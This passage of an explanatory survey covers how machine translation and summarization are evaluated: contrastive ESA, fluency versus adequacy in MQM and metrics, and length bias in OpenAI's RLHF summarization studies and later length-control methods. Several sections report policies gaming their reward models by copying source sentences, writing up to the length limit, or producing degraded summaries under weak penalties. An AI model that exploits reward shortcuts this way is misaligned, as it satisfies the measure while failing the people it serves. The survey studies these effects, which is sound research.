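WMT appears to have had raters compare translations side by side in 2026. *Pearmut* (2026), a work on evaluation software, cites the forthcoming WMT report as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The protocol was probably contrastive ESA or something close to it, though the title does not name it. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) introduced that protocol in *Contrastive ESA*, and one of them, Tom Kocmi, was also the first author of WMT's 2025 report.

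In contrastive ESA, raters see several translations of the same document at once, highlight the errors in each and score each from 0 to 100. Finding a mistake in one translation may help them notice it in another, and they need to read the source only once. Zouhar and his co-authors tested this with professional translators on English-to-Japanese output from WMT 2025. Showing three translations instead of one reduced the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17.

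However, raters also marked fewer errors, an average of 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly. The human translation rose from fifth of ten to third when raters saw three translations at a time. This could be chance, or comparing translations may have helped raters notice the better one.

### How much weight fluency should get

Fluency has little influence on MQM scores. In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German data, 34 percent of the marked errors concerned fluency, but fewer than 2 percent of these were major, compared with 24 percent of accuracy errors. The average machine translation had 1.49 penalty points for accuracy and 0.32 for fluency. Awkward style, which many readers would consider part of fluency, was a separate category and added 0.30.

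This is reasonable if the main concern is that a driver will turn up at a closed bridge. But as fewer translations contain such errors, the remaining differences are increasingly in how natural the text sounds. Popov and colleagues therefore argue for scoring accuracy and fluency separately. In their protocol, RATE, translators mark errors on a five-point severity scale and then give a score for each.

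The choice of score changed their result. When they averaged accuracy and fluency, the human translation and the best system, Dubformer, were practically tied at 83.9. When they added up errors with penalties like MQM's, Dubformer was clearly ahead of the human translation and Claude 3.5 was slightly ahead. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may already be more accurate than human translators but less fluent. Most of them work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight but came only fifth on the average of the two scores. The study covers a single language pair. It also uses only one human translation, made with unknown effort, so a better translator might have beaten the machines on both measures.

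There are good reasons to give fluency less weight than accuracy in some settings. A mistranslated drug dose does more harm than an awkward sentence, and raters disagree more about fluency. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English data, one professional's fluency penalties were almost twice the average, while another's were only a little over half the average. Raters' accuracy penalties ranged from 28 percent below average to 31 percent above. Separate scores at least let a hospital and a publisher of novels apply different standards to the same evaluation.

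### Metrics that favor adequacy

The preference for adequacy carries over into automatic metrics. Shayegh and colleagues studied this by classifying each error in WMT's MQM data as an adequacy error or a fluency error, then adding up the penalties for each type. For instance, a translation with one major mistranslation and two minor grammatical errors has an adequacy penalty of 5 and a fluency penalty of 2.

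When one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, widely used metrics chose the more adequate system in 64 to 78 percent of pairs. Researchers might welcome this, since a metric that preferred fluent errors would be worse, but the way they test metrics also favors those that prefer adequacy.

In its standard test, WMT judges a metric by how closely its ranking of systems matches the ranking by total human penalties. Adequacy dominates those totals, partly because errors of meaning get larger penalties and partly because the systems that entered happen to differ more in adequacy than in fluency. Shayegh and colleagues wanted to remove only the effect of which systems entered.

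The researchers created artificial systems by regrouping existing translations. Suppose three systems have translated 100 passages. The researchers rank the three translations of each passage by their adequacy penalties. The first artificial system gets the most adequate translation of every passage, the second gets the middle one, and the third gets the least adequate. Repeating the process with fluency penalties produces three systems that differ widely in fluency. A test that uses both sets has large differences in both adequacy and fluency, and it needs no new human ratings.

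With the artificial systems, the metric CometKiwi XXL fell from first of 13 to seventh, and the researchers' own version of MetricX rose from seventh to third. A developer could choose a different metric just because the test contained different systems. The new test still favored adequacy. In pairs where adequacy and fluency gave opposite rankings, the total penalties matched the adequacy ranking 74 percent of the time, down from 86 percent, and a metric trained only on adequacy errors came first.

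No real system writes the most fluent translation of every passage, so a metric that does well with artificial systems may be less useful for comparing real products. Shayegh and colleagues take no position on the right balance between adequacy and fluency. Their method is most useful for checking what a metric rewards before using it to train or select a translation system.

### The argument against leaving out the source

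In August 2026, Gain and colleagues argued that evaluation without the source text is not translation evaluation. A metric that uses only the translation and a reference may predict human scores well, but they think it measures agreement with the reference instead of adequacy. They want researchers to rely mainly on quality estimation metrics, which score a translation against the source without a reference. Researchers now use these mostly when they have no reference.

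Several metrics score a translation using both its source and a reference. Gain and colleagues tested which of the two matters more by taking 6,902 good translations and replacing either the source or the reference with an unrelated one. The average score from the metric COMET fell from 0.882 to 0.840 with an unrelated source and to 0.446 with an unrelated reference. The drop was about ten times as large with the unrelated reference, even though the translation still matched its source.

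The imbalance was much smaller for newer metrics. The wrong reference did 1.5 times as much damage as the wrong source for XCOMET-XXL and 1.3 times as much for MetricX-24. For translations out of English, the two affected MetricX-24 about equally.

An unrelated reference is an extreme test, because evaluators rarely use one by mistake. Heavy reliance on the reference may do little harm when the reference is good. References with a subtle error, such as the wrong day, are a greater risk, and replacing the whole reference doesn't show how a metric would handle them.

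Leaving out the reference doesn't necessarily make a metric less accurate, although references are usually defended on the grounds that they help metrics agree with human raters. In Shayegh and colleagues' standard test, MetricX-24 chose the better system 88.8 percent of the time without a reference and 88.0 percent with one. Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, became less accurate at choosing the better system when it saw the source as well as the reference, falling from 89.1 to 87.6 percent. They attribute this to the model's weakness in comparing languages and don't consider it a reason to omit the source, and GPT-3.5 is now long out of date.

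The argument implies that human raters should know both languages and judge adequacy before they see any reference. But Gain and colleagues tested only metrics, so their results don't show how many fluent errors such raters would catch.

Length also affects quality estimation. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang and colleagues joined up to five consecutive passages of professionally edited translation, which they assumed to be free of errors. All six metrics they tested gave the longest versions lower scores than the single passages, by 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100 depending on the metric and language. They also compared 1,759 pairs of shorter and longer translations of the same text that two professional raters had judged equally good. Metrics trained on human ratings tended to score the shorter version higher, in up to 60 percent of pairs, while model judges ranged from nearly neutral to scoring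 the longer one higher about 59 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's lower scores for long passages to training data with few long, error-free examples, and greatly reduced the problem by training the metric to predict errors relative to length. Human MQM scores also tend to get worse as passages get longer, because longer passages have more room for errors, and Freitag and colleagues limited raters to five errors per passage partly for this reason.

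## How OpenAI's 2020 summarization study measured the effect of length

A reward model can learn raters' shortcuts as well as their standards. This happened in two OpenAI studies of summarization. The policy learned to copy sentences in the 2019 study and to write longer summaries in the 2020 study. In 2020, the researchers also estimated how much of the policy's success came from the extra length.

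### Summarizers that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 to summarize CNN/Daily Mail articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Some Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", and these summaries served as references. OpenAI's raters, called labelers, read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers trained the main reward models on 60,000 such choices, which they kept collecting as the summarizing model changed.

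The policy became what the researchers call a "smart copier". It copied 71 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 percent of those in its news summaries word for word from the source. But it copied selectively. Its summaries began with the article's first three words for 78 percent of all news articles, but for only 1.4 percent of those that opened with a label such as "Winner:".

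By majority vote, labelers preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. They preferred lead-3, the first three sentences of the source, to the policy's summaries 55 percent of the time for Reddit and 60 percent for news.

Copying has an advantage, since a sentence taken from the source usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate the references. The instructions told labelers to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but didn't discourage copying.

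Labelers also preferred copied text to the references, even though the researchers considered the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message, so accuracy doesn't explain this preference. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same one 61 percent of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent agreement.

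Ziegler and colleagues kept the length of the policy's summaries within a narrow range. The policy could write up to 75 tokens, and the researchers cut each summary at a line break between the 55th and 75th token. During training, they gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without such a break. They cut lead-3 in a similar way, at the end of a sentence, so neither could gain much of an advantage by being longer.

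The references had no such minimum. In one published example, about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the reference has 27 words and the policy's summary has 50. The 96 and 84 percent figures may therefore partly reflect length, or the extra facts that fit in a longer summary, as well as copying.

### Closer work with labelers

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with larger models and much closer supervision of the ratings. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which gave them less reason to rush.

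New labelers practiced on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They continued to compare labelers' choices with their own, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers.

A labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might overlook. The labeler then read the post, chose between two summaries, and rated their confidence in the choice on a nine-point scale.

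On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. The labelers had evidently learned the researchers' standards, but both groups could still have shared a bias.

Those standards also gave labelers a reason to prefer longer summaries. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. A labeler who chose the longer of two summaries because it better conveyed the essence of the post was following the instructions. The researchers also defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, so a system gained nothing by leaving space unused, as in NIST's early contests.

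To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only posts whose references had 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. This filter ensured that the references would overlap in length with the policy's summaries, as the later adjustment for length required. The researchers had also noticed that references under 16 tokens were usually poor. When they scored the references excluded for length with their reward model, the scores were lower on average. This is weak evidence that the excluded references were worse, because the reward model also tended to give longer summaries higher scores.

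The length limit did not apply to every stage of the study. The reinforcement learning stage used a larger set of 287,790 posts with references of any length, since it needed only the posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the study with open models, reports summaries of up to 169 tokens among the comparisons OpenAI released.

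### From a choice to a reward

The released data contain 64,832 pairwise comparisons of Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used them to train a reward model that reads a post and a summary and gives the summary a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which summary a labeler will prefer:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If summary A scores one point higher than summary B, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a labeler will prefer A. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the model so that the summaries labelers chose tend to score higher. The comparisons don't include the reasons for a choice, so if longer summaries win more often, the model can improve its predictions by scoring longer summaries higher.

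The policy starts as a supervised model, one trained to imitate the references. It then writes summaries of many posts and changes to make high-scoring ones more likely. Its full reward includes a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model:

reward = r − β × ln(policy's probability of the summary / supervised model's probability of it)

The researchers set β to 0.05 for their main policies, so a summary would lose about 0.12 points if the policy was ten times as likely as the supervised model to write it.

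The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for summaries similar to those it was trained on. When the researchers weakened the penalty, labelers at first liked the policy's summaries more, then less and less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. One heavily trained policy's summary of a post from a man who wanted to take up gymnastics included "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the rest of the summary was longer and no better.

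### How length reached the policy

With a suitable penalty, the policy wrote sensible summaries that were close to the length limit. OpenAI explains that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that its models "converged to the longest allowable length".

The difference in length was small in the human data. Huang and colleagues found a median of 32 tokens for the summaries labelers preferred and 30 for those they rejected. They counted tokens slightly differently from OpenAI, whose limit of 48 comes to 53 by their count. A modest preference for length can still have a large effect on a policy, because training pushes it to use every feature that raises its score in every summary it writes.

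The 48-token limit stopped the policy from writing longer summaries. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's program always generated exactly 48 tokens, discarded everything after the end-of-summary marker, and gave a score of −1 if the marker never appeared. Under this scheme, the policy could raise its score by writing almost up to the limit, but would be penalized for running past it.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), summaries from a policy trained on human feedback were also longer, averaging 161 characters, compared with 132 for those from a supervised policy.

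Stiennon and colleagues directly tested whether their reward models favored longer summaries. They had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other labelers to choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people and the two reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, preferred the edited version.

| Effect of the edit | People | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
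|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

The larger reward model matched people closely when an improvement added text, but recognized improvements that removed text about 10 points less often than people did. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones for shortening edits, 62.6 percent for the larger model and 76.4 percent for people.)

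People also preferred the shortening edits less often than the lengthening ones. This could be a mild length bias, or the cuts may have improved the summaries less than the additions did. People still chose the shortened version about three times out of four, so they were not simply picking the longer summary.

The overall averages imply that when labelers were given a short summary to improve, about three quarters of their edits made it longer. This suggests that many of the original summaries left out useful information, in which case a preference for longer ones was partly justified.

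The researchers also tested the reward models on pure padding, which Sun and colleagues' study of summary length had not done. They first compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6 percent of the time, but the larger one did so only 58.4 percent of the time. They then added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The larger model scored the original higher 74.5 percent of the time, and the smaller one only 34.3 percent. Each model was thus poor at rejecting one kind of padding. But a doubled title is an odd summary, and the reward models had probably seen few like it in training.

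Another test compared the preferences of labelers and reward models with a rule that always picks the longer summary. In each row of the table, both summaries came from the same model, so differences in quality between models could not affect the result.

| Source of both summaries | Labelers agreeing with length | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller supervised model, Reddit | 54.4% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
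| Larger supervised model, Reddit | 56.9% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| Larger human-feedback policy, Reddit | 55.8% | 62.0% | 59.8% |
| Larger supervised model, news | 62.4% | 60.6% | 64.7% |

For Reddit posts, labelers preferred the longer summary only 54 to 57 percent of the time, slightly more often than chance. The reward models favored longer summaries more often than labelers did when the summaries came from the larger supervised model and the human-feedback policy. For news, labelers preferred the longer summary 62.4 percent of the time, close to the 66.9 percent rate at which they agreed with each other.

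These figures probably understate how much length matters when summaries come from different models. Two summaries of one post by the same model tend to be similar in length, especially if the model usually writes up to the limit. A difference of two or three tokens will rarely decide a comparison.

Reward models still have this problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 in which reward models' scores rise with length regardless of content. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), for instance, found a strong correlation between length and score in a reward model trained on conversations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favored wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them.

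### Estimating preferences at equal length

The policy's summaries were longer than the references, so Stiennon and colleagues estimated how often labelers would prefer them at the same length. They did this by statistically adjusting the comparisons they already had, rather than collecting new ones between summaries of equal length.

They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome depend on several factors at once. Written out, their model is:

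ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ(A) − θ(B) + γ × ln(L(A) / L(B))

Here P is the probability that a labeler prefers policy A's summary to policy B's, and L is the length of each summary. Each policy has one value θ, which represents how much labelers like its summaries apart from their length. γ represents how strongly the ratio of the lengths affects the choice.

The regression can estimate θ and γ separately because the difference in length between the two policies' summaries varies from post to post. Policy A's summary may be much longer than B's for one post and about the same length for another. The coefficient γ, which measures the effect of length, will be positive if A wins more often when its summary is much longer, and near zero if A wins just as often whatever the difference in length.

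The researchers estimated the preference at equal length by setting the length ratio to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the last term is 0 and only the difference between the two θ values remains.

Suppose θ(A) − θ(B) is 0.62, γ is 1, A's summary has 40 tokens, and B's has 32. The length ratio is 1.25, and its natural logarithm is about 0.22.

- **With the actual lengths:** The sum is 0.62 + 0.22 = 0.84, which corresponds to a 70 percent chance that the labeler prefers A.
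- **At equal length:** The sum is just 0.62, which corresponds to 65 percent.

These inputs are invented, but the real result was similar. OpenAI reports that evaluators preferred the larger policy's summaries to the references 70 percent of the time, or 65 percent after adjusting for length. If 50 percent means the two are equally good, the adjustment reduced the policy's lead by about a quarter.

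Length mattered somewhat more in the comparison with supervised training, where Stiennon and colleagues estimate that it explained about a third of the gap between the larger human-feedback policy and the supervised model of the same size. Someone who looked only at the unadjusted scores would therefore overestimate how much human feedback improved summaries of a given length.

The researchers also plotted the results by summary length. The human-feedback policy beat both the reference summaries and the supervised model at every length plotted, so its lead is unlikely to have come from length alone.

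In a separate evaluation, labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The human-feedback policies did better than the supervised models on all four, particularly coverage. Labelers gave 45 percent of the larger policy's summaries a 7 for overall quality, compared with 23 percent of the references and 20 percent of the larger supervised model's summaries. The gain in coverage suggests that the policy used at least some of the extra length to include more information.

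### The first three sentences of a news article

The researchers also tested their Reddit-trained policies on CNN/Daily Mail articles, where the summaries differed much more in length. Labelers gave each summary an overall score from 1 to 7, and the researchers used ordinary linear regression to estimate how much the score rose with each additional 100 characters.

| Summary | Average characters | Overall score | Increase per 100 characters |
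|---|---|---|---|
| Larger human-feedback policy | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

T5 is a model trained on the news references. Lead-3 received the highest score. It was also about 50 percent longer than the references.

To find out how lead-3 would do at the references' length, the researchers started with the difference of 475 − 314 = 161 characters and applied lead-3's own rate of increase:

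6.23 − 0.34 × 1.61 = 5.68

The adjusted score is still higher than the references' 5.54, but the gap shrinks from 0.69 points to 0.14. The same calculation gives lead-3 a score of about 5.69 at a length of 316 characters, which is below T5's score.

In 2019, the researchers had thought labelers were wrong to prefer copied sentences to the references. In the 2020 study, they read the labelers' explanations and largely agreed with them. Labelers scored lead-3 (the article's first three sentences) at least three points higher than the reference for 20 of 143 articles, and preferred the reference by a similar margin for only 7. Of the 20 lower-scored references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that wasn't in it.

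Both defects probably arose because the references were originally bullet points on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. One article reported that a Dutch technology company had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference covers who built the robots and what they were made of, but leaves out the company and the event. The reference received a 3 and lead-3 received a 7, a preference that labelers could have had without any length bias.

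The researchers estimated that leaving out these 20 articles would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, which is most of the original 0.69-point gap. Adjusting for length also removes most of the gap, about 0.55 points. The two corrections add up to more than the gap, so they must overlap or at least one must be too large. They may well overlap, because a reference that omits a key point is often both shorter and worse. Leaving out the 20 articles on which the references did worst also favors the references, because it keeps the 7 on which lead-3 did worst.

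### Assumptions behind the adjustment

The regression for Reddit uses the same γ for every policy, which assumes that additional length has the same effect on all summaries. The news results make this doubtful, because the increase per 100 characters varied across the ten sources of summaries tested, from 0.14 points for the references to 1.28 for the smaller human-feedback policy. If the effect varies as much on Reddit, a single γ will be too large for some policies and too small for others.

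Estimating the effect separately for each source, as the researchers did for news, creates a different problem, because the result depends on which text is adjusted. They adjusted lead-3 down to the length of the references, but they could equally have adjusted the references up to the length of lead-3. At the references' own rate, this would raise their score only to 5.54 + 0.14 × 1.61 = 5.77, and lead-3 would be ahead by 0.46 points instead of 0.14.

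The regression also can't separate useful coverage from padding. The short summary of the bridge report has 6 words, the fuller one 17 and the padded one 19. With γ equal to 1, the length term relative to the short summary is 1.04 for the fuller one and 1.15 for the padded one. The adjustment therefore discounts both by nearly the same amount, although only the fuller one adds useful facts.

If labelers preferred longer summaries mainly because they covered more, the policy's real advantage for a reader was closer to 70 percent than to 65. The policy may also have learned when extra words were worth including, which is part of writing a good summary. The length-adjusted figure of 65 percent is still useful for comparing how well the systems write in a fixed space.

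The same uncertainty affects attempts to build reward models that ignore length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favored the longer answer.

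Another problem is extrapolating beyond the range of lengths in the data. On Reddit, the length limits reduced this risk. But because the policy usually wrote close to 48 tokens, most comparisons at equal length must have involved a long reference. The 65 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy would do if it had to summarize a post in 25 tokens.

Extrapolation is much riskier for news. OpenAI states that the larger human-feedback policy's summaries rate higher than the references after controlling for length. The published averages support this only if the policy's score is extrapolated from its average length of 175 characters to the references' 314. At 0.87 points per 100 characters, that gives 5.25 + 0.87 × 1.39 = 6.46. But the policy's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so 314 is more than four standard deviations above their average, and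 the policy would rarely if ever have written one that long. Extending the same line to lead-3's 475 characters gives a score of 7.86, which is above the scale's maximum of 7.

Shortening the references to 175 characters instead gives 5.54 − 0.14 × 1.39 = 5.35, slightly above the policy's 5.25. This estimate is safer because the references varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 119 characters. The published figures therefore do not show whether the policy or the reference writers did better at equal length.

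Adjusting the results afterwards is also only as accurate as the fitted relationship between length and preference, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* acknowledges when it reuses the method. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI instead asked labelers to take length into account while comparing summaries.

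## Length budgets, limits and enforced equal length

Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length after collecting their comparisons, so their result depended on the regression they chose. Researchers can also deal with length earlier, by telling raters how to treat it, making the summaries equally long, or training the summarizer to keep to a set length.

### Giving each summary a budget

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu and his co-authors trained GPT-3 models to summarize whole books, mostly fiction, averaging more than 100,000 words. A program split each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Labelers compared summaries at each level, judging them only against the text the model had summarized at that step.

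The researchers did not want the policy to write up to its limit again, as it had in 2020, so they asked labelers, in effect, "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?" In their example, summary A has 100 tokens and summary B has 200. The labeler imagines that each summary had a budget equal to its length and picks the one that used its budget better.

Suppose a skilled writer could fit five important events from a chapter into 100 tokens and eight into 200. If A contains four events and B contains five, A has achieved 80 percent of what was possible and B only 63 percent. A should win, even though B tells the reader more. If B contained seven events, it would reach 88 percent and win. (These numbers are invented, and the labelers did not have to count events.)

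This is close to what Sun and colleagues did when they divided each system's score by that of a baseline of the same length. But they measured their baseline, while labelers have to imagine what a good summary of each length would contain. A labeler who thinks only six events fit into 200 tokens would score B's five events at 83 percent and prefer B.

Like Sun and colleagues' normalized score, the budget instruction doesn't determine how long a summary should be, so a perfect 40-token summary and a perfect 200-token summary would tie.

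Wu and his co-authors combined the budget with a coverage rule that everything in a summary had to be important and nothing left out could be more important than what was included. Labelers were generally supposed to penalize minor details as well as serious omissions. Under this rule, the padded summary of the bridge report would lose credit for mentioning that the bridge crosses the river. The rule is less clear about "is currently shut and will remain shut", which repeats a fact instead of adding a minor one, but the budget discourages such repetition because it uses up words.

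The researchers also varied the length of the human-written summaries that the model first learned from. They gave the writers a range of target lengths, typically between half the limit and the limit, and let them go 20 percent over or under. As a result, the model produced summaries of different lengths, which labelers could compare.

Wu and his co-authors report that length had an insignificant effect on summary quality, so they saw no need to control for it. Their appendix gives no figures for this, such as a correlation or a sample size, and describes no comparison group that judged summaries without the budget instruction. The instruction may have prevented a length bias, but the coverage rule could have had the same effect, or the summaries may have been too similar in length for a bias to show. Researchers could test the instruction by giving the same pairs to two groups of labelers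 and explaining the budget to only one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the policy was not under strong pressure to write more. It did not often reach its length limits. When the researchers doubled the limit at the higher levels from 192 to 384 tokens partway through the project, typical summaries stayed much closer to 192. A policy that received more reward for every extra sentence would probably have used more of the new space. But the policy had learned from human-written summaries of roughly 100 to 200 tokens, and its training penalized large departures from what it had learned, so imitation could also explain the length of its summaries.

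### What a hard limit leaves open

The limits were 128 tokens for a summary of a passage, 192 at the next level and 384 at every level above that. If a summary ran over, the researchers cut off the excess before labelers saw it, much as NIST had done in its contests. The limits also helped the input fit in the models' 2,048-token context window. At the second level, the models had to read 10 to 13 earlier summaries together. Thirteen summaries of 128 tokens come to 1,664 tokens, which leaves room for the model to write its own.

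A limit caps the length of summaries but doesn't make them equally long. Under a limit of 128 tokens, one summary can still be twice as long as another, and a rater with a length bias can still favor the longer one. Truncation can also cut off the end of a sentence, and a rater may then mark the summary down for the resulting incoherence.

Researchers still use hard limits when they train summarizers on Reddit posts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a policy that could generate at most 50 tokens. GPT-4 then compared the policy's summaries with ones Reddit users had written. The limit applies only to the policy, so the win rate can still depend on which summary is longer.

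A short limit can be a handicap when the references are long. Wu and his co-authors faced this problem when they used automatic metrics to test their models on BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries. Their final summaries were much shorter than the references, so they joined the summaries from one level down and submitted those instead.

### Making the summaries equally long

The simplest way to get summaries of equal length is to select them. *Blind to the Human Touch* started with 2,000 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and WikiSum and kept only those with human summaries of 95 to 105 words. This left 286 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 276 from WikiSum, about 14 percent of each. The results may not hold for the excluded articles, whose summaries were shorter or longer.

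Enforcing a summary length lets a study keep all its articles. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 *Guardian* science articles, with a target length of 10 percent of the article. Four model judges with access to the article then compared the summaries in pairs. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was both a summarizer and a judge. No human raters took part.

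The summarizers' first drafts varied greatly in length:

| Summarizer | First drafts within 10% of the target | Median length of first drafts, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% |

Zarei and colleagues take the low rates as evidence that asking for a word count doesn't ensure compliance. But their prompt asked for a summary of "at most" the target length, so a GLM-4.5-Air draft at 23 percent of the target complied, even if it was unhelpful. The table better supports the conclusion that a maximum alone does not produce summaries of equal length.

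To equalize the lengths, the researchers had a program count the words in each draft. If a draft was more than 10 percent over or under its target, the program reported the difference and the model revised the draft. After five failed attempts, the model started over with a lower stated limit, but the program still checked the draft against the original target. Only 4 of the 800 summaries were still outside the range after 100 attempts, and these were within 17 percent of their targets.

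When the judges compared first drafts, the longer summary won 74 percent of the pairs in which they picked a winner. After the revisions, it won 57 percent (55 to 59 percent, depending on the judge). The average length gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. The correlation between length difference and verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

The drop from 74 to 57 percent does not measure length bias. A draft a quarter of the target length must leave out a great deal, and half of the six possible pairings of summarizers involved GLM-4.5-Air, so a fair judge would often have preferred the longer draft. When a draft was too short, the model also received a message inviting it to add "more important details", so short summaries gained coverage as they grew. This would make them win more often even with an unbiased judge.

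It is also unclear why longer summaries still won more than half the time, since one extra word can hardly make a summary much more impressive. Perhaps the better summarizers tended to write slightly more within the permitted range.

When the summaries were nearly equal in length, their order often decided which one the judge chose. With the article placed before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the summary in the same position for 53 percent of pairs after the researchers swapped the order. Even the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, did so for about a quarter of pairs. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't easily tell which summary is better. They reduced the problem by letting judges declare a tie and having them analyze each summary before comparing the two. Even then, swapping the order affected a median of 43 percent of verdicts on informativeness,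 compared with 4 percent on fluency. Two summaries of the same length can contain different facts, and it is still hard to decide which facts matter more.

All the judges were language models, so the study can't show how often people would have preferred the longer drafts or whether equal lengths brought the verdicts closer to human ones.

An alternative to repeated revision is to generate several drafts and keep the one closest to the target length. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) reports that this works well if a model's drafts vary enough for some to fit, but adds little if nearly all are far too long or too short. Revision helped most with longer targets, which models were less likely to meet at first. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the length-controlled summaries to uncontrolled ones 50 to 54 percent of the time for three of the methods tested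 and 62 percent for a fourth. By this measure, controlling length did not seem to make the summaries worse.

### Controlling length during training

Checking and revising every summary takes time, and it doesn't correct a training process that keeps making summaries longer. Researchers can counter that pressure by changing how the summarizer is rewarded during training. In *SERL*, for example, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on CNN/Daily Mail articles without any human ratings. The model wrote four summaries of each article and judged them in pairs. The more comparisons a summary won, the higher its reward.

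Two rules controlled length. A win counted only if the winning summary was between 80 and 120 percent as long as the losing one. Within that range, the researchers weighted each win as follows:

value of a win = (length of the losing summary) / (length of the winning summary)

If a 500-token summary beats a 550-token one, the win counts as 550/500 = 1.10. If the 550-token summary wins, it counts as only 500/550 = 0.91. A win over the 500-token summary counts for nothing if the winner has 700 or 300 tokens, because it is 40 percent longer or shorter. Summaries that are much longer or shorter than the others on the same article therefore tend to do badly, which discourages sudden changes in length. The weighting also makes slow growth less rewarding.

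Average output stayed around 600 tokens during training with these rules, but passed 1,000 tokens within a few rounds without them. These figures probably include reasoning that the model wrote before each summary, since a published example of a trained model's summary has only about 165 words.

The length grew even though the prompt already listed conciseness as a criterion and told the model judge not to let length influence its choice. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini, which preferred summaries with more details even when these had little to do with the main idea. In response, the researchers spelled out two criteria in its instructions. Neither case shows how well human labelers follow a budget instruction, but both are reasons to test such an instruction rather than assume it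 works.

The length rules kept the summaries shorter, but Ou and colleagues report no win rate for a model trained without them, so we don't know whether readers would have preferred the longer summaries. In the final test, judged by GPT-4o, the trained model's summaries had a 63 percent win rate against the original model's, counting ties as half a win. They were also about 12 percent longer, so some of this lead may come from length.

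Another approach is to reward the summarizer directly for meeting a target. Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions in Learning Prompt-based Length Control*, trained two small language models to follow length instructions such as "within 100 words". A reward that is the same for every summary under the limit has an obvious weakness, because 30 words earn as much as 95. One of the rewards that Fujikoshi and Okadome tested therefore falls as a summary gets further from the limit in either direction. For summaries with a maximum length, it is:

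- **Over the limit:** reward = exp(−0.01 × words over the limit)
- **Under the limit:** reward = exp(−0.005 × words below 90 percent of the limit)

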